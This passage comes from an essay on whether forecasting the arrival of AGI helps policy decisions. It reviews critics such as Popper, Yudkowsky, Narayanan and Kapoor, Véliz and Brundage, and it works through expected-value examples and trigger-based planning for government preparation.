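Predictions based on trends are harder to defend. In a passage quoted on the website Farnam Street, Popper wrote that even careful observation of one developing caterpillar would not help anyone predict that it will become a butterfly. Someone who extended its growth curve would predict a bigger caterpillar. A biologist can predict the butterfly because she has seen other caterpillars develop, but nobody has seen another species develop AI. Forecasters who extend METR's graph can compare it with the histories of other technologies, but none of those technologies took over the research that improved them.

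Popper accepted predictions that certain social developments will follow under certain conditions, and applied his argument only as far as new knowledge affects the outcome. In *The same old historicism, now on AI*, Perone (2017) makes the same criticism of Kurzweil and other futurists, but objects only to their presenting personal predictions as science. Popper's argument supports little more than that objection. It counts against deriving the date 2029 from a law of accelerating progress, but not against giving a 30% chance and listing the assumptions behind it.

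### Yudkowsky's refusal to name years

Yudkowsky has a more psychological reason for not giving dates. In the 2021 essay that attacked calculations like Cotra's, he called naming particular years "a cognitively harmful sort of activity". He had avoided turning his intuitions into probabilities because he feared the numbers would be worse than the intuitions. He also thought dwelling on dates was bad for people's mental health.

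The surveys of AI researchers give some support to his first worry, because the answers depended so much on how the question was asked. A vague belief that AI might come fairly soon could be more sensible than a number somebody made up to fill in a box.

An unstated estimate still affects what a person does. Yudkowsky admitted in the same essay that his own behavior seemed to reveal a median well before 2050. So he had a forecast, but other people could only guess at it. They couldn't score it or find the mistake in it, as nostalgebraist did with Cotra's.

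One reader defended him by comparing the situation to being forced to play Russian roulette once a year, with the number of bullets depending on the state of AI technology. The reader argued that a player should spend their time trying to escape, not calculating the year of their death. The reader conceded that the escape plan might depend on the date, and it easily could. If the only safe way out were a tunnel that takes ten years to dig, a player facing one loaded chamber in six each year would have about a 16% chance of living to finish it, and should try something quicker and riskier. With one loaded chamber in a thousand, the chance would be 99%, and the player should start digging.

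### Narayanan and Kapoor on numbers without a basis

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue that a government that limits people's freedom because of a probability has to be able to explain that probability to them. They argue that nobody can do this for the chance that AI will cause human extinction.

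Astronomers can explain their estimates of the danger from asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and know enough physics to work out from these how often a large one should occur. Extinction caused by AI has no similar past cases and no comparable theory, so forecasters have to rely on their own judgment. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts gave estimates between 0.25% and 12%, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

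A forecaster's good record on other questions is little evidence that their forecasts of rare events are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything they forecast. The first always reports it. The second does the same unless it is below 1%, in which case they report 1%, and so they overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Someone comparing their Brier scores would need around a trillion forecasts to be fairly sure of seeing the first forecaster score better.

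Even when experts give numerical forecasts, officials may treat them only as general reasons for optimism or worry. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%. She was reassured by the kind of figure that experts had used to express their fears.

This criticism seems right about extinction, but Narayanan and Kapoor do not extend it to every forecast about AI. They accept forecasts of test scores and economic effects, because such events happen often enough for forecasters to build a track record. The date of AGI falls between the two, because it is a single event but forecasters can check some of the growth rates and shorter-term forecasts that lead up to it.

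Hickman (2024) replies in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities can be useful for policy even when an event is unique. Hickman has an interest in the answer, as an employee of the forecasting website Metaculus. Aryeh Englander's comment under the original essay is harder to dismiss. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to avoid restricting AI development and to adopt policies that help even if the risk is negligible. Englander points out that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, and that policies should also help if the risk is high.

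They answer that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to limit freedom. This principle is reasonable for a ban on releasing AI models, but it matters much less for a decision to hire people who can test them, because that limits hardly anyone's freedom.

A year later, in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argued that a date for AGI would be useless even if it were accurate. They contrasted AGI with the first nuclear weapon, which everybody could see had exploded and which changed the world at once. With AGI, they argued, nobody will be sure when it has arrived and businesses will need decades to put it to use, so a company's announcement that it had built AGI would give officials no reason to act.

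Narayanan and Kapoor make an important exception for AI that improves itself without limit. They doubt this will happen, but they admit they could be wrong and want systems that would give early warning of it. The AI Futures Project forecasts something close to this event, the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher. So even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about AGI, forecasters could choose a more useful milestone.

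### What people with opposite forecasts agree on

In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote an essay with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. Those three had median forecasts of 2030, 2035 and 2033, respectively, for AI that can do virtually everything the best people can do. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform AI at many jobs for at least another 50 years.

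Despite this gap, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025), in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, agreed that AI companies should disclose their safety measures and let independent auditors test their systems. They also agreed that governments should strengthen protection for whistleblowers, hire people who understand the technology, and watch for any company that tries to automate its research in secret. They opposed letting current AI control nuclear weapons or other critical systems.

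Within a year, the AI Futures Project had moved its forecasts much earlier, and every policy on the list still made sense. This is the best evidence that people can prepare without agreeing on a date.

But the list leaves out the most disputed measures, such as limiting the speed of AI development or halting it. The five also wanted researchers to find measurements that would show which future is coming, "the sooner... the better". They presumably thought the answer would affect what people should do.

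### Véliz on prediction as power

The philosopher Carissa Véliz is concerned more with what people use predictions for than with whether they are accurate. In *Prophecy* (Véliz and Green, 2026), a podcast about her book of the same name, she calls most public predictions about society "power plays in disguise". In her example, an executive who says that everyone will soon use AI for everything is trying to sell AI. People who accept the prediction as fact buy the product and make the prediction come true.

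*What Ancient Prophets and AI Have In Common* gives an older example. King Louis XI of France planned to have his astrologer thrown out of a window, but first asked him how long he had left to live. The astrologer had no basis for a prediction, but he answered that he would die three days before the king, and Louis let him live.

Véliz wants people to treat predictions as "invitations for defiance" and to prepare for the future instead of predicting it. She objects most to predictions about individuals. If every employer uses similar software to predict who will do a job well, someone it rejects may never get the chance to prove it wrong. She accepts predictions about whole populations, which public health depends on, and she checks the weather forecast.

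Her description fits some AI forecasts well. The New World's *Everyday philosophy* applies it to Eric Schmidt, who was booed when he told graduating students in Arizona that AI would become part of how work is done, whatever path they chose. Schmidt did not say how likely this was or what it depended on, so he left the students nothing to decide.

A forecaster's motive to mislead, however, doesn't prove that the forecast is wrong or show in which direction to correct it. Anthropic, for example, publicly understated its research speed. A prediction can also spur people to act. Véliz recalls that in 1971 Muhammad Ali predicted an easy win over Joe Frazier to intimidate him, but Frazier fought harder than ever and won. Frazier could defy the prediction only because he had heard it. Likewise, a government can act to prevent a disaster only if someone has warned it that one is possible.

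Preparing also requires some idea of what is likely. Véliz mentions climate change as a case where companies should prepare because nobody knows what the world will look like in a hundred years. But to decide how high to build a sea wall, an engineer needs to estimate how often the water will reach each height.

Véliz even makes a forecast of her own when, asked about the threat from AI much smarter than people, she says "We're very far away from that." A listener who believes her will see no reason to prepare for such AI soon. People who refuse to discuss dates often assume a late one, and because they have not written it down, they may not notice.

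### Whether better dates would change decisions

In *Why AGI Timeline Research/Discourse Might Be Overrated* (2022), Miles Brundage, who then worked on policy at OpenAI, agreed that people should plan differently for AGI in one year than for AGI in a hundred. But he thought that between those extremes they should mostly do the same things as fast as they can. Companies need better ways to assess the risks of their systems, and governments need competent staff and serious regulation, whether AGI is ten years away or thirty.

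He had partly tested this at work. In 2020 he and his colleagues were confident that AI would get much better at producing text and pictures within two years. They were right, but knowing this in advance did not help them much. People still had to study each new system when it appeared, find risks that nobody could have anticipated, and coordinate with other organizations.

In 2025 the head of PauseAI US, a group that campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development, complained that following every forecast makes people plan worse. Some treat the median date as a deadline. They mistakenly give up a good project that would achieve the most in 2029 and spend months looking for a quicker one, which is usually worse. If there is a 20% chance that AI will make a project pointless before it produces results, the project keeps about 80% of its expected value, so a quicker replacement has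 to be at least 80% as good to justify switching.

Several people who replied to Brundage thought dates mattered more than he claimed. The researcher Carl Shulman pointed out that some precautions can absorb almost any amount of money. If the chance of powerful AI within ten years doubles, a funder should be willing to pay twice as much for a precaution that works only if AI arrives by then. Brundage accepted that large investments in a favored AI company might be an exception to his rule.

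Another reader, who does technical safety research, would choose different work depending on the deadline. With five years left, this researcher would improve the most promising current methods, whatever their faults. Ten years would leave time to look for new ideas, and 20 would leave time to train other people and build up the field. It mattered a lot to the researcher whether the deadline was five or ten years away, but hardly at all whether it was 20 or 25.

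In October 2024 Brundage wrote that he had changed his mind, though for another reason. He now thought that most policymakers won't act unless a problem seems urgent, so if it is urgent, somebody has to explain credibly why. Experts had warned about pandemics for years before COVID, and governments were still unprepared. If Brundage is right, officials may need a date before they act, even if they may not need one to know what to do. That is a good reason to publish honest forecasts, but it also gives campaigners a reason to prefer early dates, whatever the evidence.

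### RAND's scenarios and the costs of bad timing

Sarma and colleagues suggest a way to use forecasts without believing any particular one. Defense planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without agreeing on its probability, because the scenario is plausible, would have serious consequences and would be hard to deal with. Sarma and colleagues want governments to plan for AGI within a few years on the same basis. They consider forecasts of a specific year among the weakest evidence available, and give much more weight to the growth in computing power and investment, and to the fact that several methods now point to earlier dates than they used to.

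People often argue that governments should prepare for AGI to arrive early, because preparing too late would do more harm than preparing too early. If AGI comes in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, companies may release dangerous systems without safeguards. If it comes in 2050, a government that prepared in the 2020s will have spent money too soon, but its testing laboratories and skilled staff will be useful anyway.

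The opposing argument is that acting too early does more harm than it seems to. Badly designed rules burden small companies more than large ones, and they can block uses of AI that would make people safer. They can also discourage research, and nobody can count the inventions lost as a result. Officials easily overlook these harms because they are spread over many people and years. And if any chance of catastrophe justifies a precaution, the same reasoning would justify precautions without limit.

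Sarma and colleagues separate policies that are useful in every scenario from those that make sense only if AGI comes early or late. The first group includes building expertise in government and the ability to test AI systems. The second includes strict safety rules that take effect soon, as well as waiting to see what happens to jobs. Even waiting takes preparation, because a government needs years to pass the laws and set up the offices that would support people who lose their work.

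Governments can reduce the harm from acting too early by choosing measures they can reverse. Brundage takes this advice from David Collingridge, who argued that people know too little about a technology early on to regulate it well, and that by the time they know enough, the technology is hard to change.

### Whether anyone can prepare without probabilities

Suppose that spending 10 now would prevent a loss of 100 if AI arrives within five years, and would be wasted otherwise. If the chance of arrival is p, doing nothing costs 100p on average, while preparing costs 10. A government should therefore prepare if

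100p > 10, that is, if p > 10%

If preparation is worth funding whenever the chance that machines will surpass human abilities is above 10%, a government does not need to know the year or the exact probability. An official who puts the chance at 20% and one who puts it at 80% can approve the same budget.

One might try to leave out the probability by comparing the worst mistakes. A government that prepares for AI that doesn't come wastes 10. A government that fails to prepare for AI that does come loses 100 instead of 10, which is 90 more than it had to lose. By this reasoning, the government should prepare because the second mistake is worse.

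But this reasoning would equally justify preparing for an alien invasion. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that governments don't worry much about one, and the obvious reason is that it is extremely unlikely. Sarma and colleagues tell planners to choose "plausible" scenarios, which requires the same kind of judgment. Planners need some idea of how likely an event is, though not a precise number.

The chance needed to justify preparing also depends on the size of the loss. If the possible loss is a million instead of 100, a chance above 0.001%, rather than 10%, is enough to justify spending 10. The argument from unequal costs becomes unreliable at such low probabilities, because nobody's forecasting record could show that they can tell a risk of 0.001% from one a hundred times smaller. Evidence about whether a chance is above or below 10% is much easier to find.

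### What a better forecast is worth

A government that puts the chance that AI is coming at 30% will spend 10 to prepare. With perfect foresight, it would spend the 10 only when AI was coming, which happens 30% of the time, so it would spend 3 on average. Perfect foresight is therefore worth 7 to this government, and no real forecast can be worth more.

Most forecasts add little to a government's decision about whether to prepare. Suppose a new study raises the estimated probability that machines will surpass human abilities by a given date from 30% to 40%. If the government was already going to prepare at 30%, even an excellent study would not affect that decision.

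A study has value only if it could change the decision. Suppose the government thinks a study is equally likely to lower its estimate to 5% or raise it to 55%. If the estimate falls to 5%, the government can choose not to prepare and accept an average loss of 5, which is 5 less than the cost of preparing. This has a 50% chance of happening, so the study is worth 2.5.

The table shows how much perfect foresight is worth at different starting probabilities.

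| Chance of AI within five years | Best choice without foresight | Average cost of that choice | Average cost with foresight | Value of foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Wait | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 10% | Either | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 30% | Prepare | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| 90% | Prepare | 10 | 9 | 1 |

Foresight is worth most to a government that can hardly decide, and little to one that is already nearly sure.

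Better forecasts can be useful when preparing is expensive. Suppose the only effective precaution costs 35 and prevents a loss of 100, so it is worthwhile only if the probability of that loss is above 35%. At 30%, the government waits and expects to lose 30. A study that is equally likely to move its estimate to 20% or 40% is worth 2.5, because half the time the government would pay 35 to avoid an expected loss of 40, saving 5. If the precaution cost only 10, the study would be worth nothing, because the government would take the precaution at either estimate.

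### Which disputes need a date

These calculations explain why Kokotajlo and Narayanan could agree on so much. Audits and government expertise cost little compared with the harm they might prevent, and they are useful for the AI that already exists. Anyone who sees even a modest chance of serious trouble should support them now, whether they expect AGI in 2030 or 2060.

| Decision | What it depends on |
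|---|---|
| Protect whistleblowers and require audits | Problems with today's AI are reason enough |
| Hire government staff who can test AI | Whether the chance of dangerous AI in the next decade is more than very small |
| Choose between improving current safety methods and training new researchers | Whether the deadline is closer to five years or twenty |
| Start a project that takes several years | Whether it will be finished in time |
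| Slow or halt AI development | How likely dangerous AI is soon, and how much the delay would help |

The head of PauseAI US considers a pause sensible on any timeline, and supporting one doesn't require knowing the year AGI will arrive. But halting the whole industry costs far more than running a testing laboratory, so justifying a halt requires a higher probability of harm or a much larger possible loss. A voter who thinks AGI is fifty years away could sensibly support the laboratory and oppose the halt.

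Even a small revision to a forecast can matter for projects with a fixed length. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The change made no difference to a company planning a one-year security upgrade, which would finish well before either date. But a 30-month upgrade started that month would end in October 2028, which met the old date and misses the new one. A company planning the longer upgrade should have looked for a faster plan if it trusted the forecast.

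### Triggers in place of dates

A government can also postpone some decisions until it sees a particular sign of AI progress. Sarma and colleagues propose that planners reconsider any assumption that AGI is far away once AI can complete several-week software projects by itself, or once it has largely automated more than half of AI research. People can agree on such triggers in advance even if they expect AGI in different years.

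The first trigger may not be far off, since two working weeks are about 80 hours and Todd's estimate for the best available models was already 30 to 40 hours. But whether AI has reached it depends on the success rate required and the kind of project. The second trigger is harder to observe because most of the evidence is inside the companies. Even METR, with access to Anthropic's private data, could only guess how much of the company's speedup came from AI. Sarma and colleagues therefore want companies to develop standard ways of measuring how much of their research AI does.

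A trigger is useful only if it leaves enough time to prepare. Suppose a government needs two years to set up a testing center, and dangerous AI arrives one year after the trigger. The government should have started a year before the trigger. To choose a good trigger, planners have to estimate how long after it the danger will arrive.

So triggers still require forecasting, but they replace a forecast of when AGI will come with a forecast of what will happen in the year or two after a particular event. This is an improvement because forecasters have done fairly well over one year and can learn from their mistakes.

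People may also see the sign and do nothing. Yudkowsky's essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* begins with a 1968 experiment in which psychologists let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Five of the eight groups of three did not react to the smoke or report it, even when it made them cough. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time.

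Sarma and colleagues note that no single AI result changed government policy much, even as AI passed professional examinations and mastered tests that researchers had expected to remain difficult for years. They nevertheless advise against "trip wires" that would automatically trigger a fixed response, because nobody can foresee what the right response will be.

A government could instead commit in advance to a review. The law might require named officials to meet within 30 days of the trigger and publish either a new plan or their reasons for keeping the old one.
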